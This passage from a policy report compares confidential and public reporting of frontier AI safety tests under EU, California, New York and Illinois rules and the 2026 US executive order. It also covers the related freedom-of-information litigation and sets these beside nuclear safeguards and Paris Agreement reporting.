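| What the public sees | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | A summary of release assessments and results, by release day | The same as in California, and a list of registered developers | The same as in California, and a redacted audit report with a summary |
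| Who can check a redaction | The AI Office, which has the full report apart from national security redactions | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | The auditor, for its own report; officials get only a redacted copy |
| Maximum penalty for a false filing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for false company details | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

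The Illinois amounts come from a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, Illinois can also penalize a company that fails to get an audit.

### Are confidential reports more candid?

Supporters of confidential filing argue that a company is more likely to admit a weak safeguard or a badly run test to a regulator than to the public, because a report read by only a few officials is less likely to cause embarrassment or lawsuits.

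The EU's model reports should be more detailed than public ones, because they must include the reasons for release, the limits of safeguards, future plans and raw samples. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report on Astra was likewise more detailed than the public system card.

The Code can require a company to supply every relevant test result, but it can't make the company run a test that might go badly or write frankly about its doubts. OpenAI wrote its Safeguards Report for its own leaders, who had good reason to want the truth and couldn't fine the company. The AI Office can impose fines, so a company may be more guarded with it than with its own staff.

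Confidentiality also has two opposite effects on a company's incentive to disclose a problem. A company that cared only about money would admit a problem when doing so cost less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Confidential filing lowers the cost of admitting a problem, but it also lowers the chance of being caught, because fewer people read the filing and can notice that something is wrong. For example, a company in California with a 10% chance of being caught and a $1 million penalty would face an expected penalty of $100,000, and delaying a popular product by a few days could easily cost more. Companies and their staff have other reasons to be honest, but confidentiality alone doesn't guarantee that they will be.

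Whistleblowers can make it more likely that a false filing is exposed. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Illinois protects whistleblowers too, but the amended New York act has no protections of its own. Such protections may do more than confidentiality to keep filings honest, since an employee who knows the real test results can spot a false report much more easily than an official can.

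Legislators and regulators can also make it less risky for a company to admit a problem. The signatories of the EU Code recognise that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That helps with accidents after release, but the Code has no similar wording for model reports, in which a company might have to admit that a safeguard failed in testing. A company that expects a confidential filing to become public, for example because of a court order, may write it almost as cautiously as a press release. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and outside evaluators agree in advance on how to handle legally required disclosure.

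There seems to be no direct evidence that confidential filings about AI are more candid than public reports. Outsiders can't gather it because they can't read both. The AI Office could compare developers' filings with their published summaries and report, without naming developers, how often a summary left out a serious finding. California couldn't make that comparison for release tests because it doesn't receive the fuller version.

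### Trusting the regulator

Critics of confidential filing reply that the public, which can't read the reports, still has to trust officials to read them, understand them, and act on what they find, even when the company is powerful or popular with the government.

Of the agencies that receive these filings, only the EU's AI Office specialises in AI. California's filings go to an office that mainly responds to emergencies, and New York's go to a department that regulates banks and insurers. Carahsoft notes that the Illinois agency will have to build new systems to handle large amounts of highly technical information. An office that has no AI specialists and doesn't get the underlying tests will find it hard to question a summary saying that a company has assessed its internal risks and found them acceptable.

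When a report is secret, outside readers also cannot catch ordinary mistakes like the conflicting o1 scores in the 2024 joint reports. A similar mistake in a model report would remain uncorrected unless someone at the AI Office noticed it.

This objection is strong against the American filings. Officials there see only summaries, which the pooled reports don't have to mention, and the public can't find out whether anyone asked a follow-up question. The objection is weaker against the EU Code, because the AI Office gets the results and the samples, can ask for more, and can compare what a company tells officials with what it tells everyone else. The public still has to trust the AI Office to do this. The Commission could earn some of that trust by publishing how many model reports it received, how many it questioned, and how many companies then changed something, none of which would reveal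 a trade secret.

### Company filings and a state's pledge

All these laws bind companies, while the example pledge binds a state, so a filing is only indirect evidence of whether the state is keeping the pledge. A developer can file a complete and accurate model report on tests it ran itself, even if no public body has tested the model. A state could also test every model thoroughly while a company broke the law by failing to report one.

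A filing is stronger evidence when it names the testers. An EU model report has to cover the outside evaluators, so if a government institute was among them, the AI Office would probably know. California's transparency reports only have to summarise how far third parties were involved, so a company could leave out that one of them was a public body.

The laws also cover a different set of companies from the example pledge, which applies to those of a single country. The EU Code applies to models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operated in New York. The AI Office could hold good evidence about whether the United States had kept a promise to test its companies' models, but it couldn't freely publish that evidence and has no duty to judge whether another government has kept its promises.

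California's transparency reports come close to a public list of big companies' releases, and the Commission should have a good list of its own because developers must notify it of models with systemic risk. The required reports on release tests are due by release, apart from the EU's short extension, but the test dates may not be public. The laws leave the testing to developers and the outsiders they choose, and none requires a test by a public body. The AI Office can judge how thorough the tests were, while state officials and the public mostly have summaries, which in California and New York may leave out the help a model could give human hackers. The consequences visible to outsiders are mainly fines for breaking the reporting rules or a company's own framework, and the public might never hear of it if the AI Office made a company strengthen a safeguard.

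## The United States after June 2026: tests the public cannot see

Outsiders can learn from the law which confidential filings are due, but they learn much less about the US government's own tests of frontier models. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and since June 2026 security agencies have been building a second, classified process under a presidential order. Since then, the government has published almost nothing about the results and has refused to release the rules.

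### From five agreements to a halt

By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, under President Biden. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, those agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

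Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May. In the same announcement, NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. Other large American developers, such as Meta, were not on the list.

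The Commerce Department removed the announcement later that month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished the executive order.

The centre was already in a weak position. In April the White House had forced out its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job.

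In June, the week after President Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put the order into effect. The Journal's sources were anonymous. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

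Later reporting leaves little doubt that the halt happened. Transformer described it as a fact in July, and so did the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* on 8 November. If officials meant the halt to last only until the new rules were ready, it should have ended in early August, when the White House said it had finished them.

CAISI kept testing throughout, so the halt affected what the public could learn but, as far as outsiders can tell, not whether the government examined new models.

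### What the halt interrupted

When the halt came, there was no ongoing series of public reports on unreleased American models. The last such reports appear to be the joint ones on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. The named models that CAISI publicly reported on afterwards, DeepSeek's in autumn 2025 and later Kimi K2, were Chinese and already public.

The pattern fits CAISI's instructions. When the Trump administration reorganised the centre in June 2025, the Commerce Department told it to assess both American and "adversary" AI systems, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights has no confidentiality agreement with CAISI. American developers share unreleased models voluntarily and could stop, so the centre has a reason to be discreet about them.

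American findings don't seem to reach the public through developers either. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found nothing the companies thought worth listing, or its agreements may have kept the findings private.

The main immediate loss in June was the public assessments of Chinese models, along with any prospect that the centre would resume publishing reports like those of 2024.

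CAISI has not stopped publishing entirely, although it seems to have stopped for American models. On 23 July, about six weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI and UK AISI jointly published their assessment of Kimi K3. The instruction may have applied only to American companies' models, or officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model whose weights were about to become public. The British institute, which doesn't take instructions from the White House, may also have pressed for publication. But CAISI put its name to the report, and its staff could hardly have done so against a clear order, so most likely somebody in the administration allowed it.

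The government had also withheld test findings before 2026. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise that NIST ran with a partner company, and found 139 new ways around safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, NIST never released its report on the exercise, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that such studies had been very difficult to release under Biden too. This suggests that the obstacles to publication are older than the June instruction, although the exercise was not a pre-deployment test by CAISI.

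### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump nearly signed a different order in May. That draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. He called off the announcement hours beforehand, saying he disliked parts of the order and was worried about competition with China.

Trump signed the revised version, with a 30-day period, on 2 June. David Sacks, an adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

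*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals with frontier models in its third section, which has three parts.

The first part of the order gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to test how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model should count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director and others.

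That wording could mean that the director sets the threshold, or only that the director decides which models have crossed it. Rosen and O'Brien take the second view in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

Under the order, the agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company therefore has no right to see its own model's results, and the NSA could have results that the developer never sees. In 2024, by contrast, both developers received the institutes' initial findings before release.

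In the second part, Trump told the agencies to design a voluntary framework together with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was developing was covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to give the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a two-day test would satisfy the text.

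Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These mainly protect the developer, which is handing over a valuable and possibly dangerous product. They could also stop an agency from publishing its findings, depending on how officials wrote them into the framework. The order neither requires nor forbids publication of results.

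The last part bars reading the section as authorising compulsory licensing or permission before release, so a bad score alone can't block a model under this order.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model Heron joined the framework and planned to give Heron to a group of banks on 1 June. The government could have access to the model from 2 May, test its hacking ability, and help decide which banks got it. This process would not include tests for biological misuse, because the section covers only cyber capabilities. The order therefore could not fulfil the example pledge even if every developer took part, although CAISI might test for biological misuse under its separate agreements.

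If the company refused, the NSA could still label Heron a covered model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to this on the day of the order. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, in a post that Breaking Defense quotes. He is right about the order's text, but the NSA would normally need the developer's help to test the model before release, so an unwilling company could probably avoid the label until the model was on sale.

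### The framework and the questions from Congress

The order doesn't define "covered frontier model." The Congressional Research Service listed this among the details Congress might want to examine. It also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part or if the criteria were too narrow. The agencies had until 1 August to settle the definition and the framework.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but did not publish it. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration had not said what it contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it.

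On the same day, five Democratic senators wrote to senior officials asking for an unclassified account, with a classified annex if necessary, of how the administration limits access to advanced models. They wrote because the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The senators argued that such a "black-box" process might push customers towards Chinese models. They wanted an answer within 30 days and, in the longer term, a framework set by law.

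Their letter concerned access, not the missing test reports. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking about those in August as well.

### The freedom-of-information case

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the rules on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, though some are exempt from release. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It asked for the records by 30 September in a draft order for the judge to sign, along with an index justifying anything the agencies withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026).

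The White House said some parts of the evaluation legitimately had to stay secret. A spokesperson added that it would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

In mid-September the science office released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that two senior officials had been involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining the government's GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse on software flaws, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes.

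On 30 October the government refused to release anything from the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. It had reached an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index.

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
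|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order, offered as the record of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

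The government claimed in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. It also argued that the list of partners came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

If the index's descriptions are accurate, officials were clearing partners for early access to a covered model by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The scheme therefore seems to have been running before its written rules were final.

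The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with what the government seemed to say earlier. The exemption protects classified information, but Trump's order applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, an Italian article about the lawsuit, also described the benchmarks as classified and the framework as not classified. The framework may quote classified details from the benchmarks, or officials may have classified it later. A judge could ask which explanation is right, but Bot Mutiny, a small news site, had found no ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

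Allen goes too far in writing that the administration set up the process without legal authority "of any kind". Trump invoked his general powers as president, and a programme that companies may decline needs less backing from Congress than a licensing system would. But the government doesn't help its case by choosing a draft order as its record of legal authority, and readers can't tell whether officials ever worked out what they could do if a company refused.

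A win for Protect Democracy would make public the programme's rules and perhaps the partners' names, but no test results, because the group did not ask for any. Outsiders could still start working out which models the government should have tested.

### Why 40 evaluations give no coverage rate

Because the rules and results are both secret, the main public evidence about the amount of testing is NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations. Outsiders can't work out from that figure what share of frontier models the government tested before release, even though it sounds substantial, especially for a small office.

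To find that share, an outsider would count *M*, the frontier models that the state's companies released in some period, and *D*, the number of those that a public body tested before release. The coverage rate is *D*/*M*. For the example pledge, a model counts towards *D* only if the tests covered both cyber and biological misuse.

NIST's figure counts evaluations, which is different from both numbers. One model may have had several evaluations, for example on successive versions. CAISI also tests models after release under its agreements, and it has assessed Chinese models, which the pledge doesn't cover. The count includes evaluations of some models that companies had not released when NIST announced the figure and may never release.

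The table shows three imaginary states. Each has carried out 40 evaluations, and companies in each have released 20 frontier models.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of foreign models | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Evaluations of the state's own models after release | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Evaluations of models that were never released | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Evaluations before release of models later released | 20 | 15 | 0 |
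| Different models in the row above | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Coverage rate | 100% | 25% | 0% |

All three could truthfully announce 40 evaluations. If *N* is the number of evaluations, *D* can be anything from zero to the smaller of *N* and *M*. A count of 40 is therefore enough to show that 50 models weren't all covered, but no count, however large, can show that they were. If CAISI counts cyber and biology tests separately, 40 evaluations could cover at most 20 models on both subjects.

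UK AISI's figure of more than 30 systems is a little better because it counts models rather than evaluations, but it gives no coverage rate either.

### Reasons, objections and replies

The government's best argument for classification is that a public benchmark would help its adversaries. Even Merve Hickok, one of the order's sharpest critics, accepts this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), writing that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

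Security agencies may also test better than a civilian office could. A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that agencies now felt ready to examine models themselves. NSA specialists had already reviewed the cyber tests in 2024, though the public report left out their opinions. Putting the NSA in charge makes sense if the aim is to learn what a model could do in a real attack.

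Hickok objects to the order's other omissions. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, give the Government Accountability Office a role, or make the threshold public. Smaller companies, journalists and researchers can't know what the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and others can review its decisions. She expected freedom-of-information requests to fail, and Protect Democracy's request has failed so far.

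The order doesn't prevent officials from briefing Congress, and they could protect sensitive material by following the senators' suggestion of an unclassified answer with a classified annex. OpenAI publicly describes what makes a model "Critical" for cyber risk without publishing every test behind the rating, and the NSA could do something similar for its threshold. A vague description might not satisfy Hickok, and a precise one might help a developer aim just below the threshold, but either would give the public some information without revealing the benchmark.

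Researchers at Rosen and O'Brien's institute are friendlier to the order. They welcome classified benchmarks as a step towards managing the risks systematically, but want the government to cover biological and other weapons as well as cyber, and to include models that companies use only internally. They also want qualified outsiders to help with testing, and clear expectations about what a company must do with a finding before it releases the model.

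The risk of political influence is harder to address, because officials have already intervened against particular companies. Anthropic was in a public feud with the administration when the government restricted its model in June. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and that the evaluation had little influence on the outcome. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision instead.

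There is no public evidence that anyone changed or buried a finding to help or hurt a company, but a classified process wouldn't produce such evidence even if someone had. When one company faces a forced suspension and another negotiates a limited release, outsiders can't tell whether the difference came from the models' test results or the companies' political connections.

### November and afterwards

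In September, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and CAISI became CAISSI. The centre still had no permanent leader when the Associated Press reported on it on 8 November. Burns's successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

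Critics quoted by the agency fear the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since an office that depends on the president's favour for its budget has more reason to avoid embarrassing him. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

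Money is a constraint. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press. Transformer counts $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. A bill in the House of Representatives would give the American centre a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million.

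Meanwhile, the administration has put more weight on the companies' own checks. In September, several of them signed a voluntary accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report of 4 December, says that they have promised to set up internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also want the independent committee that will judge whether they are keeping to the accord to meet by 31 January 2027. The auditors' work wouldn't count towards the example pledge, which requires a public body.

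### The five questions

Outsiders know which five companies have agreements with CAISI, but not which models it has tested since 2024, apart from a few that the companies or the press have named. Which models the order covers is also secret. Some tests took place before release, but the government hasn't published their dates. The testers are CAISI and, for cyber capabilities, the NSA. CAISI often received models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which suggests the tests were thorough, but no scores or methods for American models are public to confirm this.

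In 2024 the public could read the test results but found no sign that they had changed anything. In 2026 the results stayed secret, but the public could see consequences when the government restricted Anthropic's models and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The public record does not show whether the United States tests every frontier model for cyber and biological misuse before release or only a few of them.

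## Judging states from their own reports: nuclear safeguards and the Paris Agreement

In other fields, too, states supply most of the evidence about whether they are keeping their promises. Under nuclear safeguards, they report in confidence to an international agency that sends its own inspectors. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, they report publicly to reviewers who have little power to judge them.

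### What a state declares about its nuclear material

Since the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970, every member without nuclear weapons has had to accept comprehensive safeguards, according to a tutorial by the non-profit NTI. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that the state doesn't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets out what the state and the agency must each do.

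The state sends the IAEA an initial report on all the nuclear material that the agreement covers, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA uses this report to draw up an inventory. The state also describes each nuclear facility, including its purpose, capacity, location and layout, how nuclear material moves through it, and how the operator keeps track of that material. For a new facility, this description is due as early as possible before any nuclear material goes in.

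The IAEA divides facilities into "material balance areas", with separate accounts for the nuclear material in each. Within 30 days of the end of each month, the state reports what entered and left each area. Within 30 days of each physical stocktake, it sends a full balance. It must report any unusual loss without delay.

The central figure in a balance is the material unaccounted for, which is the amount the books show minus the amount the operator finds:

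*material unaccounted for* = (*opening stock* + *additions* − *removals*) − *closing stock*

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg. The books show 520 kg, but the stocktake finds 518 kg, so 2 kg is unaccounted for. If the measurements could be wrong by 3 kg in total, the gap is consistent with nothing being missing. If they could be wrong by only half a kilogram, the operator has to explain the gap. The IAEA has to state the amount unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is.

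### What the inspectors check

In routine inspections, IAEA staff compare the state's reports with the operator's records, check the location, quantity and composition of the material, and look for the causes of any discrepancies. They can also measure the material themselves, get duplicates of samples, and attach seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

INFCIRC/153 also limits inspectors on routine visits to the records and to "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state have agreed in advance. A facility with very little material gets at most one routine inspection a year, and a reactor gets at most a sixth of one inspector's working year. If a state objects to a particular inspector, the IAEA must propose someone else. If the state keeps refusing, the matter can go to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors.

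If the IAEA considers the state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may extend to other places. If the state refuses the extra access, the Board can call on it to act without delay, but inspectors still can't enter without its agreement.

### Who sees the nuclear data

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organisation or person. It may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for their work, but only as much as the job requires. It can publish summarised information about a state's nuclear material if the Board and the state agree. The IAEA's agreement with Iran, for example, contains the same prohibition.

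A state can also keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises and let the IAEA read them there, so the agency never holds a copy. Some proposals for AI are similar, such as having cleared inspectors read a sealed report.

The next layer is an annual implementation report, which goes to member states marked "For official use only". The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) has tables of inspection data for each state, estimated costs by state, and a chapter on difficulties, including problems with information and access. The director general asked the Board to release only the opening statement and the background to it. Those take up about the first 21 pages and leave out the tables on individual states, which begin on page 70. The full report has since appeared on a law blog, so the restriction did not keep it from outsiders.

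The public therefore gets the opening statement, in which the IAEA groups states by type of agreement and gives one conclusion for each group. The groups depend partly on whether a state has accepted an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA access to more information and places.

| States in 2019 | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation finished | 69 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
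| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation unfinished | 62 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement, no additional protocol | 44 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Older agreements covering particular material, facilities or items | 3 | What the agreements covered remained in peaceful activities |
| Nuclear-weapon states with voluntary agreements | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state had withdrawn it as the agreement allows |
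| NPT members with no comprehensive agreement in force | 10 | No conclusion |

For 69 states, the IAEA concludes that "all" nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 106, it concludes this only about "declared" material, meaning what the government reported. Even for the 69, the agency bases its conclusion on having "found no indication" of undeclared material or activities, and it never certifies that a state has no secret programme.

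As the last row shows, the IAEA publicly admits that it can't draw a conclusion about some states, so readers don't have to guess what silence means. It has since extended this to states with little or no nuclear activity that still use an outdated version of a simplified agreement, because that version puts most of the checks on hold. It made this change 20 years after its Board approved a replacement. No AI testing institute publishes a comparable list of models it can't draw conclusions about.

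### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was a member of the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In the years before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited its declared facilities and found that it had accounted for its declared material. After the war, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme, including work on enriching uranium, at places and on a scale that Iraq had never declared.

The clean findings were accurate about what they covered. In the earlier example, the declared plant's account balances to within 3 kg whether or not the state has a second, undeclared plant, because the account includes only uranium recorded at the first. Better scales and more frequent stocktakes at the declared plant would have made the finding more precise, but they would not have made the IAEA more likely to notice the undeclared one.

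INFCIRC/153 already required Iraq to declare everything, so the secret programme broke the agreement. But inspectors had no good way to find out that a declaration was incomplete. Routine visits took them only to the agreed strategic points. The IAEA could have sought a special inspection, but it needed some reason to doubt Iraq's account, and Iraq's records gave it none.

NTI attributes the reform that followed to Iraq and two other cases. South Africa revealed that it had built and then dismantled a secret weapons programme, and North Korea failed to make timely and accurate declarations and then refused to cooperate. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol. A state that signs a protocol based on it gives the agency more information and access to more places, so that staff can look for signs of undeclared activity.

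The protocol made a broader conclusion possible, but states don't have to sign one, and signing doesn't guarantee that the IAEA will draw that conclusion. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must do enough checking and deal with any anomalies it finds before it draws any conclusion. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements (about 41%). The EU (2026) told the Board in June that the number for 2025 was still 75, and that the IAEA was still evaluating 63 states with a protocol.

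States can also lose the broader conclusion. The IAEA's summary in the 2019 report mentions one state for which the agency could no longer draw that conclusion, but doesn't name the state. Someone has typed "LIBYA" beside the passage in the copy on the law blog.

An international body that checked AI tests would be in the same position as the nuclear inspectors in Iraq if it saw only the tests that a government chose to report.

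### When the inspectors can't get in

Iran is an example of what happens when a state withholds access. After Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, Iran stopped inspectors from visiting the damaged sites. About 17 months later, the IAEA still couldn't verify 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or say where 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In a restricted report of 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no material.

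Reporters had seen the 13-page report by the day it went to member states. The IAEA can also make documents public officially, as it did in June when it lifted the restriction on a Board resolution on Iran at the same meeting that passed it (IAEA, 2026). So the public knows a good deal about the agency's dispute with Iran, partly through leaks, and much less about states whose inspections go smoothly.

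The Board can also report a state to the UN if it finds that the IAEA can't verify that the state hasn't diverted nuclear material. In September 2026 it referred Iran to the Security Council, its first referral of Iran in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. By November, the IAEA had still inspected only one Iranian site since the strikes, the Bushehr power plant, and it didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025.

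Iran's complaints also show why states insist on confidentiality. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Iran wrote to the IAEA after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran wanted assurance that nobody would disclose or misuse what the agency knows. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings on Iran in the past 18 months. That doesn't prove that the findings led to the attacks, and Iran has other obvious reasons for keeping inspectors out. But Iran's enemies are among the governments that read the restricted reports, and a state that believes its declarations will help an enemy choose targets has a reason to declare less.

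### What states publish under the Paris Agreement

Countries that joined the Paris Agreement set their own climate targets and report on them every two years. According to the UN climate secretariat's page *Biennial Transparency Reports*, each report covers the country's greenhouse gas inventory, progress towards its target, policies, the effects of climate change, the financial and technical support it gives, and the support it needs. Anyone can read the reports online.

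The first biennial transparency reports were due by 31 December 2024. The German research institute Öko-Institut counted 86 submitted on time in *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* (2025), and another 12 countries sent related information without a report. About 44% of the agreement's 195 parties at the time met the deadline. That figure somewhat understates compliance, because the least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose.

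Some of the delay was predictable. In July 2024, the climate think tank C2ES had pointed out in *The Enhanced Transparency Framework in Practice* that the year's climate summit would end on 24 November, leaving little time to finish a report before the holidays.

Late reports came in quickly. The UN secretariat had 90 by 22 January (UNFCCC, *90 Parties Submit First Biennial Transparency Reports*, 2025). By 27 February the total was 105, or 78 if the European Union and its member states count as one party instead of 28 (Pingault and Martius, *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, 2025). That is 54% of all 195 parties, or 46% of 168 if the EU counts as one. Whether most parties had reported therefore depends on how the EU is counted, although nobody disputes which countries had filed.

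The number of countries that report is also a poor measure of how much the reports cover. The UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) drew on 101 reports received by mid-April, slightly fewer than the February count, perhaps because partial filings were counted differently. The countries that filed them produced about 75% of the world's emissions in 2020. Similarly, a state that tested five of its companies' nine AI models might have covered most of what people use, or might have skipped the most capable one.

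### What the climate reviewers may judge

Every report goes to a team of experts for a technical review, and then to a session where other governments can ask about the country's progress. UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *CBIT-GSP supports 46 countries in first Biennial Transparency Report submissions* describes how experts from the centre and a UN-backed support programme helped countries by reading 27 drafts, in full or in part, before they were submitted.

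The technical reviewers check whether the report follows the agreed rules, consider how far the country has carried out its own plans, and suggest improvements. They work mainly from what the country has reported and its answers to their questions, and they don't measure emissions themselves. The UN secretariat publishes their findings.

The rules that governments adopted in 2018 forbid reviewers to judge whether a country's target or domestic action is adequate, mainly because each country chooses its own target. Governments have never agreed on a formula for how much each should cut, so a reviewer who called a target too weak would have to settle a political dispute that negotiators deliberately left open. Governments also agreed that the process should respect national sovereignty and not punish anyone, partly because a country that expected a bad verdict might not have joined.

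Suppose a country emits 420 million tonnes a year and promises to reach 400 million by 2030, when policies already in force would bring it down to 390 million. Reviewers can ask how it calculated all three numbers and point out a mistake in the inventory. They can't write that the country would meet its target without new policies, but any newspaper can, because the figures are public. This partly makes up for the limits on what reviewers can say.

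### Secret data with a strong checker, public data with a weak one

The table compares the two systems on roughly the questions that the example pledge raises.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Nuclear material and facilities | Emissions, policies and progress towards its own target |
| When | Monthly changes, and a balance after each stocktake | Every two years |
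| Who checks | IAEA inspectors, who take their own measurements | Expert teams, who rely mainly on the state's account |
| What the checker may conclude | No sign of diversion, or no conclusion | Whether the report follows the rules, and how to improve it |
| What can follow | Referral to the UN Security Council | Advice and questions from other governments |
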